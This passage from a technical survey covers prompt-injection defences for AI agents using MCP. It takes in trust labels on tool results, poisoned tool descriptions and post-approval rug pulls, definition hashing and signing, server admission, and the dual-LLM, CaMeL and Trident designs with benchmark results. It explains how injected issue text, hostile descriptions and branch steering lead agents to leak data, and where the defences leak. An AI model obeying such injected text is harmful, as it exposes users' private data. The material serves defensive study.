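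The project defended the hints in a blog post in March 2026. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust the hints they provide and can use them to decide which calls need a user's approval. Hints can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to each proposed call. For example, a rule could block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. The project argued that the engine can use hints that aren't perfectly reliable if it compares them with other signals.

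The project also accepted that hints cannot guarantee anything. A developer who needs to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. The project suggested asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. If its value depends on its being true, it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. Under this test, a read-only hint from an unknown server is of little use, because its main purpose is to let the client skip a confirmation.

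An honest server can also return dangerous text. In Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub's tools, that text came from an issue written by a stranger. The host could have learned from a truthful open-world hint that the issue-reading tool might return untrusted text. But the hint describes the tool, so it would have been the same for every issue, including any written by the repository's owner. To distinguish the owner's issues from a stranger's, a server would have to mark each result.

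### A proposal to mark the results themselves

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed such marks in SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations". A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is the standard way to suggest a change to MCP. Both companies had found gaps in the protocol while using it in their products.

Morrow's summary of the first version, from November 2025, appears on the page for a related proposal, the Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*. It lists five marks for results:

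- `sensitiveHint` gives the sensitivity of the data, as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint` applies the existing idea of an open world to a result.
- `maliciousActivityHint` warns of possible malicious activity.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

A server could mark each item in a mixed result separately, such as each search hit. The host could also mark requests to tell a server about the data behind a call.

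The marks would also persist through a session. Dumbris summarises the rules: sensitivity can rise but never fall, yes-or-no marks combine by union, and attribution accumulates. In symbols, let s be the session's sensitivity level, b any one of its yes-or-no marks, and A its set of attributed sources. If result t has the values s′, b′ and A′, then:

- sₜ = max(sₜ₋₁, s′)
- bₜ = bₜ₋₁ or b′
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ ∪ A′

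The following table applies the rules to a session of the triage agent.

| The agent reads | Marks on the result | Marks on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 41 | Low, open-world; source: issue 41 | Low, open-world; source: issue 41 |
| A private configuration file | High, private; source: the file | High, private, open-world; sources: issue 41, the file |
| The project's public README | Low; source: the README | High, private, open-world; sources: issue 41, the file, the README |

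Reading the harmless README does not lower any of the marks. If the model now proposes a public comment, a host that forbids sending private data to open-world tools will block it, even if the comment only thanks the person who reported the bug. This is because the marks cover everything the agent has read, whether or not it went into the comment. They are deliberately cautious because the host cannot see which parts of the context the model used.

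The host would have to keep these marks itself. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, and each request now contains all the information the server needs to process it. A server therefore has no session in which to record what the agent has read elsewhere, and it would receive that information only if the host attached the marks to the request.

SEP-1913 is still a draft, and the July 2026 specification includes none of its result marks. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026), an interest group led by Morrow and Reichel is considering it alongside other proposals. The group treats whether results should have such annotations as an open question, and it can only make recommendations. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) has submitted a Python implementation that passes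 marks along chains of tool calls and applies policies to them. Its test scenarios include a data leak between several agents.

Related proposals address parts of the same problem. SEP-1862 would let a client get annotations for a particular call before making it, which would help with tools that read or write depending on their arguments. Others would each add a single hint, for secrets, unsafe output or trust.

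### The objection that servers can mislabel data

SEP-1913 leaves the marking to the server. One objection, from an article on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish posts, is that neither SEP-1913 nor SEP-1862 changes whom the client has to trust. A server that misrepresents what its tools do can also misrepresent the data they return.

The damage a false mark could do depends on what it conceals. A dishonest server gains little by marking private data as public, because it already has the data and could leak it without the agent's help. It gains more by marking an attacker's text as harmless, since that text could then lead the agent to misuse another server's data. A host can limit this risk by accepting marks that label a result safe only from servers it trusts, and treating all other results as open-world. It can apply this rule even if an untrusted server sends no marks, because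 it knows which connection each result came from.

An honest server can also choose marks that are wrong for a particular agent. Microsoft and GitHub have built a labelling system that shows how this can happen. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes integrity labels, which indicate whether data is trusted, and confidentiality labels, which indicate who may read it. The labels travel in `_meta`, where anyone can add fields under a name of their own. GitHub's MCP server includes them in its results if the user turns the feature on. Clients that do not recognise the labels ignore them, so the system works with existing software but protects only users whose clients support it. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add such labels to the protocol.

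The documentation for GitHub's *ifc* package on pkg.go.dev gives the reason for each label. Issues are always untrusted, even in private repositories, because an attacker could control their contents. Microsoft describes an earlier or simpler rule that trusts issues from private repositories. Files in public repositories are untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them through pull requests, while files in private repositories are trusted because only collaborators can change them.

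Each result receives one label, even if it contains many items. If a search returns nine public issues and one private one, the whole result is labelled private. GitHub's developers considered labelling each item but rejected the idea for now. Once the items are together in the agent's context, the model can copy any of them anywhere, so a "public" label on one item might allow private data to leak with it. SEP-1913's marks on individual items would have the same problem unless the host kept the items apart.

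Microsoft suggests deriving labels from the existing hints when a server supplies none. A host could treat the output of every open-world tool as untrusted and the output of every tool that requires a login as private. This is safe but crude. If the triage agent has to log in to read issues, even a public issue would count as private, and a rule against publishing private data would stop the agent from replying to it.

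GitHub's rule for files can err in the other direction because it depends on who has permission to change a repository, which GitHub can check, and not on who wrote the text. For example, when a collaborator copies an outside library into one of the company's private repositories, the comments in the library's code are labeled "trusted".

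## Trusting tool definitions and the servers that supply them

A server also sends the model text that labels on results do not cover. When a client requests an MCP server's list of tools, the server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. Each argument can have its own description. The host puts these definitions in the context, so the model reads them before it makes any call. The Model Context Protocol project describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. It recommends that a human stay in the loop.

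A definition is therefore third-party text, but a model cannot treat it quite like a tool output. A good description includes some instructions, such as to search for duplicates before opening a new issue, and a model that ignored all of them would use its tools badly. Definitions also don't arrive in tool messages, so the rule that tool messages have no authority does not clearly apply to them.

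### Poisoned descriptions and changes after approval

Suppose the maintainer connects the triage agent to a second server that translates issues written in other languages. The server's operator could write a description that explains the translation tool but also tells the model to do something with the company's private files. The model would read this description on every run, even when no issue needed translating, and could follow the instruction using the company's own file-reading tool.

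Tool poisoning works best when the user approves a tool without seeing the full text that the model will read. Invariant Labs published a security notice on the problem on 1 April 2025, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks* (pratikdhanave, 2025).

A server can also replace a harmless tool definition after the user has approved it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* calls this a rug pull, and notes that the server's operator can change which tools exist as well as their descriptions. An agent may then use a tool that nobody has reviewed. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists agents' ability to call new tools at runtime among the protocol's risks.

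Even an accurate tool description does not guarantee anything about the code behind it. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) reports that hosts rely on servers to limit what their tools do, and that servers often fail to do so. For example, file tools frequently give access to more directories than their documented purpose requires.

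### What the MCP project counts as a vulnerability

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the specification and in the official software kits for building clients and servers. The vulnerabilities it covers include authentication and authorisation bypasses, injection and memory-safety bugs, sandbox escapes, session hijacking, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data.

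The project also lists behaviours that are intentional. The stdio transport is one of the most common subjects of mistaken reports. With this transport, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Both programs may have the same privileges. The software development kits do not protect either one from the other, since a malicious server can already run any code once the client has started it. If a report shows only that one program can crash or overload the other, the project treats it as an ordinary bug. The project treats it as a security matter if the same code is reachable over a network or allows an escape from a sandbox. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges is responsible for isolating it.

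Reviewing a local server's tool descriptions does little to protect the user's machine, because the server can read files there without the model's help. Poisoned descriptions matter more when the server is remote or confined to a container, because it may then be able to reach private data only by influencing the model.

A hostile description in a valid message exploits no bug in the kits, so it seems to fall outside the policy. Not everyone accepts the project's view of the stdio transport. Tom's Hardware reports that the security company OX Security found a vulnerability in it that lets unfiltered, user-controlled input reach the command that starts a local process.

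### Optional rules that the official kits leave out

Under the mid-2025 version of the MCP specification, a server that had declared support for change notifications "SHOULD" send one when its list of tools changed. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for good reason, rather than a requirement, which would be marked "MUST".

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, found that the official TypeScript kit sends the notification and the official Python kit does not. The Python kit has a function that sends it, but the code that adds a tool never calls that function. Yang and colleagues then looked for similar omissions across the whole specification, which they divided into 275 clauses. Only 59, or 21.5%, were unconditional requirements. Another 78 applied under certain conditions, such as when a server uses HTTP, and the remaining 138 were recommendations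 or options.

Their program first converted each of the ten official kits into a common format that lists the kit's functions, its calls and the conditions for each call. For each clause, a language model generated search terms, found matching entries in the list and read the corresponding source code. It then judged whether the kit implemented the clause. If its confidence was too low, it tried new search terms and, as a last resort, searched the entire codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87 and found omissions in 1,270 cases (46%).

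To measure accuracy, human experts reviewed 20 clauses per kit that the program had flagged as missing and 20 that it had not. They found that the kits actually implemented 14% of the flagged clauses and lacked 13.5% of the others. The results for Python were the least reliable, with seven false alarms among the 20 flagged clauses.

A second program checked whether each omission would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message, and it classed 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable. Because it flagged almost every omission, the check does little to separate dangerous gaps from harmless ones. The expert review did not cover this step.

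Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. One of the high-priority reports showed that the Python client could send a server an access token issued for a different server. Another acknowledged report concerned a much smaller problem, a missing setting for how often programs check that a connection is alive. Twenty of the 26 reports were about the Python kit, so they are weak evidence about the other nine kits. The 1,265 figure is better understood as a list of places to look than as a count of vulnerabilities. The maintainers seem to have found it useful in that way, since they invited Yang and colleagues to contribute to the project's conformance tests.

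Adding the missing notification to the Python kit would not stop a rug pull. The server sends the notification, so a dishonest operator can suppress it whichever kit the server uses. The notification would help clients keep up with honest servers, but to detect a dishonest change, a client has to compare the definitions itself.

### Storing a hash of each definition

A client can make this comparison with a hash function such as SHA-256, which converts any text into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The host stores the fingerprint when the user approves a tool and recomputes it whenever the server sends the definition again.

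Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for an agent governance toolkit, includes such a check. The gateway stores separate hashes of each tool's description and schema, along with the times they first and last appeared. If either hash changes, the gateway raises an alert at the highest of three severity levels.

A match proves that the description and schema are the same as the ones the host stored, but not that they were safe. A description that was poisoned at approval will match every time. Microsoft therefore adds a scanner that checks definitions for warning signs, such as invisible characters, encoded text and references to other servers. The scanner also flags a tool whose name is within two single-character edits of a tool name on another server. These rules can catch crude attacks, but an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid a known pattern. The scanner's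 built-in patterns are only samples, and Microsoft's specification calls for a warning in the log when the scanner runs on them.

Legitimate updates also change the hash. A host that stores only the hash can alert the user to a change but cannot show what changed, so it should keep the old text as well. If updates are frequent, users may start approving them without reading them.

### Looking up the publisher in a registry

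A stored hash doesn't help the user decide whether to trust a server initially. The MCP project runs an official registry, in public preview, where developers list their servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry holds information about each server, including where to find it and how to run it, but not the server's code.

The registry ties each server's name to an account or domain that the publisher controls. A developer who signs in through GitHub as alice can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`, and the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example`. A listing therefore shows that someone who controlled the account or domain published the entry, but not that the server is safe. The project leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse its listings.

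Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The project removes malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers from the registry, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. Other registries also have weak checks. OX Security got a test payload into nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Signing definitions and messages

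A digital signature can link a definition to its author wherever the client obtained it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the text has not changed since it was signed. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding signatures to MCP. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and it expired on 14 September 2026.

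In Sharif's design, each author has a "passport", a credential that links a public key to an identity and a web origin such as `https://example.com`. To sign a definition, the author's software:

1. collects the tool's name, description and argument schema, and the author's web origin;
2. writes them in a standard form, because two programs can write the same data differently and so produce different hashes;
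3. computes the SHA-256 hash of the result;
4. signs the standard form with the author's private key.

The client verifies the signature and the passport, checks that the author's origin matches the server's, and compares the hash with the one it stored earlier. It still needs the stored hash because an author can also sign a new, hostile definition. If the hash has changed, the client alerts the user, rejects the tool or accepts the change, depending on its settings. The signature adds evidence of who wrote the definition, which is useful even on first contact, when the client has no stored hash.

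The signed data does not include the behaviour hints or the output schema, although Sharif describes the hash as covering the whole tool. Microsoft's fingerprints also leave out the hints. A server could therefore change a tool's read-only hint from false to true without changing the hash, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run the tool without confirmation.

Sharif also proposes that both sides sign every message. Each message includes the time it was sent and a random number that the sender never reuses, so the recipient can reject copies and, by default, messages more than about five minutes old. The signature stays with the message, so another program can later check which party sent it, whereas ordinary web encryption protects a message only while it travels over the connection.

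Sharif states that a malicious operator can put a valid signature on a poisoned definition, and that software should not treat the signature as evidence that a tool is safe to use.

### Admitting a server before its first call

An organisation may want to approve servers itself instead of relying on whoever published them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) distinguishes this approval from web encryption, which confirms that the client reached the server at a given address, and OAuth, which confirms that the user may use it. Neither establishes that the organisation has approved the server as a source of tools, or how sensitive the data sent to it is allowed to be.

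In Metere's system, the server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document identifies the server and its publisher and gives the highest level of sensitive data the server may handle. The host keeps a list of trusted signing keys, with the levels each key may approve, and locks the list at startup. Before the first call, the host checks that:

- the document is valid, declares an MCP server and has a signature;
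- the signing key is on the list, has not expired and may approve the stated level;
- the signature matches the document;
- the server's level is at least as high as the level the task requires;
- the server's address is among those named in the document, if it names any.

A host in strict mode refuses the connection if any check fails, while one in permissive mode gives a warning. In either mode, the host keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each server, because approving a server does not mean approving every tool it offers. For Google's Gmail server, the list might allow the agent only to search messages and create drafts. If an injected instruction led the model to call a tool that deletes every message, the host would refuse the call before sending any request to the server.

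Metere had a language model generate 14,378 forged documents and 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, and the host rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the code compares names and signatures correctly, but it does not measure what an attacker could do with the permitted tools. A smaller set of tests showed that an earlier version accepted a genuine document presented from the wrong address, which Metere fixed by adding the address check.

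The system runs in Metere's own product, Enclawed, but public MCP servers do not publish the signed document. For Gmail, Enclawed instead uses a connector that its developers signed themselves. Metere argues that only the MCP project can solve this problem, by adopting a shared format. The project's Security Interest Group lists server attestation among its topics.

Admission does not prevent rug pulls. The list of permitted tools identifies them by name, so a server can rewrite a permitted tool's description and the host will still allow calls to it. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor that would compare each definition with an earlier version. Admission would help the monitor by proving that both versions came from the same server.

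### A known publisher and an unsafe output

The table shows which problems each measure would reveal if it worked as designed.

| Problem | Stored hash | Registry listing | Signed definition | Attested admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor offers a tool under another publisher's name | Only if the definition differs | Yes, if the impostor tries to list it | Yes | Yes |
| The definition is hostile from the start | No | No | No | No |
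| The definition changes after approval | Yes | No | Yes, with a stored hash | No |
| The server's code changes but the definition does not | No | No | No | No |
| An honest tool returns a stranger's hostile text | No | No | No | No |

Identity checks have some value against a hostile tool definition because they let the organisation identify whom to block or hold responsible. They are much less useful against text written by a stranger. Every check in the table could have passed during Invariant Labs' attack through a GitHub issue, because the server was genuine.

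If the triage agent's issue server signed its messages, the result containing issue 41 would arrive with a valid signature. The host could prove that the server had sent exactly that text, but the person who filed the issue would still have written it. Metere's admission check does not inspect content sent over an approved connection, a job Metere assigns to separate filters.

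## Keeping tool outputs away from the model that plans

A framework can also keep untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the tool calls. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, moves data between the two models and executes the calls.

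### Handling text by reference

Suppose the maintainer asks the triage agent to summarise issue 41. The work then goes as follows:

1. The privileged model calls the issue-reading tool and asks the controller to store the result as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the issue and stores its text. It tells the privileged model only that the call has finished.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
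4. The controller gives the issue's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the maintainer, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model has handled only two names, not the text they refer to. An instruction hidden in the issue can distort the summary, but it cannot make the agent open a private file, because the only model that can open files has not read the instruction. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

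Willison allows one exception. The controller can pass on an answer it can check against a fixed list, such as "bug", "feature request" or "question". It must hold back free text, even if several models have rewritten it, because a summary can still contain an injection.

Willison nevertheless called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. A summary shown to the user can still contain a link that sends private data to an attacker's site, so the controller has to restrict links and images. The design also assumes that users do not paste untrusted text into their requests.

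### The right action with the wrong value

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the design, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The privileged model correctly plans to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and an instruction in the notes can make it return an attacker's address. The agent then makes the planned calls but sends the document to the attacker.

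The agent in this example still has control-flow integrity, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it. An agent's control flow is its selection and sequence of tool calls. It has integrity if the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which branch runs but cannot add a new one. The dual-LLM pattern protects control flow in this sense, but not data flow, meaning the values that the calls receive.

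### How CaMeL tracks each value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds protection for those values. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool runs.
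2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program and makes the tool calls. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function, to extract a piece of information from a text.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. The tags record the value's sources and its permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and it returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

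CaMeL's interpreter computes each argument itself, so it can track which earlier values went into that argument. This gives the framework a much more detailed record than a message role or the session-wide marks proposed for MCP.

Hardy's compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given file. CaMeL provides similar information by deriving the tool calls from the user's request and using tags to show who else contributed to each argument.

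### An address extracted from a document

Suppose the maintainer has an assistant that can read files and send email, and types: "Send Bob the release plan. His address is in the meeting notes." Bob works for a partner company whose staff can edit the notes. The planner might write this program:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.md")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
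plan = read_file("release-plan.md")
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Release plan", body=plan)
```

The planner sees the maintainer's request, the tool descriptions and its own program. It never sees the notes, the plan or Bob's address. `EmailAddress` is a schema that makes the quarantined model return something in the form of an email address, but any address will satisfy it. When the program runs, the values have these tags:

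| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file | Staff of both companies |
| `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Staff of both companies |
| `plan` | The plan file | The maintainer's colleagues and Bob |
| `"Release plan"` | The planner's program | Anyone |

A policy for `send_email` might allow a call if the user typed the recipient's address in the request, or if the recipient is allowed to read the body. Here the address came from the notes, so only the second condition can allow the call.

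| Address that the quarantined model returns | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual address | Allow | Bob receives the plan |
| An attacker's address | Deny | The attack fails |
| Bob's new address, which the plan's list of readers lacks | Deny | A legitimate task fails unless the user approves the call |
| A colleague's address | Allow | The wrong person receives the plan, but could already read it |

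The policy cannot distinguish Bob's new address from an attacker's, since both come from an untrusted file and neither is on the list. It does limit the harm a wrong value can do, but someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool that needs one.

Willison points out that this separation can also help privacy. The planner has to be a capable model, probably one in the cloud, but a smaller model on the user's own machine could extract data from the documents. The company that runs the planner would then never receive them.

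### Where the tags can fail

CaMeL protects only against the information flows it tracks, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks. The first occurs when a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that branch runs. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. Outsiders do not write CaMeL's programs, so an attacker can exploit this leak only if the plan happens to contain such a branch.

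The second leak is outside the program, in the untracked retry loop that runs CaMeL's interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that cover the whole programming language. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking environment.

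Refused tool calls can also leak private information. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who sees the arguments of a refused call can learn about private notes if the quarantined model's answer depended on those notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless, so an agent that reports its errors in public comments should omit the arguments.

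CaMeL's tags can disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. They configured no policies, so the experiment tested only control flow. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then put the summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the messaging agent's planner, which added an email to an outside address.

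Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and another for data with its tags. In their tests across several models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the two channels. The last two rates are close, but their example shows that the protection of separate agents does not extend to the whole system. The second channel reduced utility somewhat, though not by much with the strongest models.

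### Six published design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL among six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each design deliberately limits the tasks an agent can do.

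| Pattern | Restriction | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model does, if the text arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call without tools processes each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | The answer for its own document |
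| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by reference | The values behind the references |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a complete program in advance | Values, and the choice among branches in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt from the context once it has served its purpose | The first action, if the untrusted text is in the prompt |

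A simpler design is sometimes enough. With map-reduce, the triage agent could send each issue to a separate quarantined model, which would have to choose one of four labels. Ordinary code would then apply the label and post a standard reply. A stranger could get an issue mislabelled, but could not affect other issues or make the agent open a private file. However, the agent could not answer questions that its standard replies did not cover.

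### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list CaMeL's published GPT-4o results beside figures for an undefended agent. They used the published results because they could not fully reproduce them. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports new runs of CaMeL with two later models.

| Model | Agent | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
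|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undefended | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Undefended | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Undefended | 86.6% | 86.8% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | CaMeL | 46.4% | 50.8% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026), also about a rival design, reports a similar but harsher result. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when it was not under attack.

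These zeros are stronger evidence than a zero for a trained model would be. Rewording an attack cannot change CaMeL's plan, because the planner never reads the attack. The policies may still miss some harmful values, and AgentDojo tests them only against the attacker goals it includes.

CaMeL is expensive to run. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) reports that, on the median task, it requires 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Trident* reports that a run with GPT-4.1 cost 3.4 cents with CaMeL and 1.2 cents without it. Whether CaMeL's protection justifies the lost utility depends on the model. With GPT-4o, attacks disrupted the undefended agent so badly that CaMeL completed slightly more tasks under attack. With Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL nearly halved utility and brought no measurable security benefit, because the undefended model already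 resisted every attack in the benchmark. CaMeL would help such a model only against stronger attacks, such as those *AutoDojo* generates.

Much of the lost utility comes from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with four newer models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, on the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment. CaMeL completed four to six tasks with the policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. Garby and colleagues also found that switching on the policies halved CaMeL's utility in the banking environment. With the policies off, however, untrusted text could supply any recipient or amount.

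### When the next step depends on what a document says

The rest of the difficulty comes from planning in advance. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content:

- In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all its details, as when changing an address to one given in the request.
- In a "param-open" task, the user names the action but some details are elsewhere, as when paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file.
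- In an "action-open" task, the content determines what to do, as when the user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list on a web page.

CaMeL can write a program to pay the bill, although a policy may block the payment if the payee's details come from an untrusted file. The to-do list is harder because the planner does not know which tools the program should call. The maintainer's request to deal with the new issues has the same problem, since one issue may need a label, another a reply, and a third a search for the file that contains the bug.

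According to *Trident*, only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way. Even if CaMeL failed all 20, they would account for only about half of the 40 percentage points it lost with GPT-4.1. *Trident* therefore introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on the same content that contains the attacker's text.

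Without attacks, CaMeL completed 7.4% of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5. No attack succeeded against it. Across 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, with and without attacks, it completed the task in 116. In 574 of the others, a policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. The policies had been written for AgentDojo, and policies designed for ReplanInject might have blocked fewer legitimate calls.

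Other kinds of defence also perform poorly when the content an agent reads determines what it must do. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more dynamic tasks, compared five defences with an undefended GPT-4o agent. All the defences that used GPT-4o lost much of their utility on AgentDyn, although most had completed more than half of the tasks in AgentDojo.

### Longer plans and repaired plans

A fixed plan can handle different situations if it includes branches for them in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planner writes a program that covers likely situations, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. At each point, the program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expected condition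 and follows the matching branch.

CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while these plans averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. About half of each plan covered situations that did not arise. The design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts per task, but completed 28% of the same tasks when given only one.

More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false content on the screen leads the program down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Neither comparing the page's code with the screenshot nor asking a second model reliably prevented this. A policy on tool calls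 would also help little, because the tool only clicks at a position on the screen, and the effect of a click depends on what is there.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness of fixed plans. CaMeL may detect a policy violation only after most of the work is done. Their system converts the program into a model of its possible paths and checks rules against all of them before any tool runs. One rule might require a human's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the system returns that path to the planner and requests a corrected program. This avoids wasted runs and repairs some faulty plans, but the planner must still specify in advance which actions the task might need.

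### Letting the planner learn a little

Some work in 2026 instead lets untrusted content change the plan under supervision. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes the most permissive version, in which the agent reads every tool output normally and a separate mechanism checks each consequential call against the user's request. A search result may supply the identifier of a report that the user wants to send, but it cannot add a second recipient.

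In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) hide untrusted text from the planner by default but let the agent ask the user to endorse it. If the user confirms that a to-do list with ten items is genuine, the planner can read the list and carry out all ten without asking again. A user who overlooks an injected eleventh item would endorse that too.

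*Trident* limits how much information reaches its planner. The planner never reads untrusted text, but it can query a quarantined model about that text during the task. It receives the answer only if the question has a fixed, finite set of possible answers. For free text, it receives only a reference, as in Willison's design. A monitor written in ordinary code deducts each answer from a budget measured in bits. An answer with k possible values uses log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer uses one bit and a choice among four categories uses two. The monitor deducts from a second budget, for feedback, when a step's success or failure could reveal something about hidden data.

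Let β be the budget for answers and σ the budget for feedback. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, untrusted text can lead to at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. Suppose the triage agent asks whether issue 41 reports a bug and which of four components it concerns. The answers cost three bits, and learning that the query succeeded costs one more. If the planner learns nothing else, the stranger who wrote the issue can choose among at most 16 sequences.

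The bound grows quickly. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, and even 24 bits in total would allow more than 16 million sequences. A single bit can also select a harmful action if the policies permit it. In the main experiments, the budgets were too high to stop anything. *Trident* attributes the results to hiding the text, to policies written without reference to that text, and to user review.

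Under attack, Trident completed 54.2% of ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1 and 64.4% with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9.8% and 8.8% for CaMeL on the same tasks. Trident asked the user for about one approval per run. If the user approved everything, 4.1% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 3.4% with Sonnet 4.5. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attacks succeeded. A Trident run with GPT-4.1 cost about ten cents, compared with six for CaMeL.

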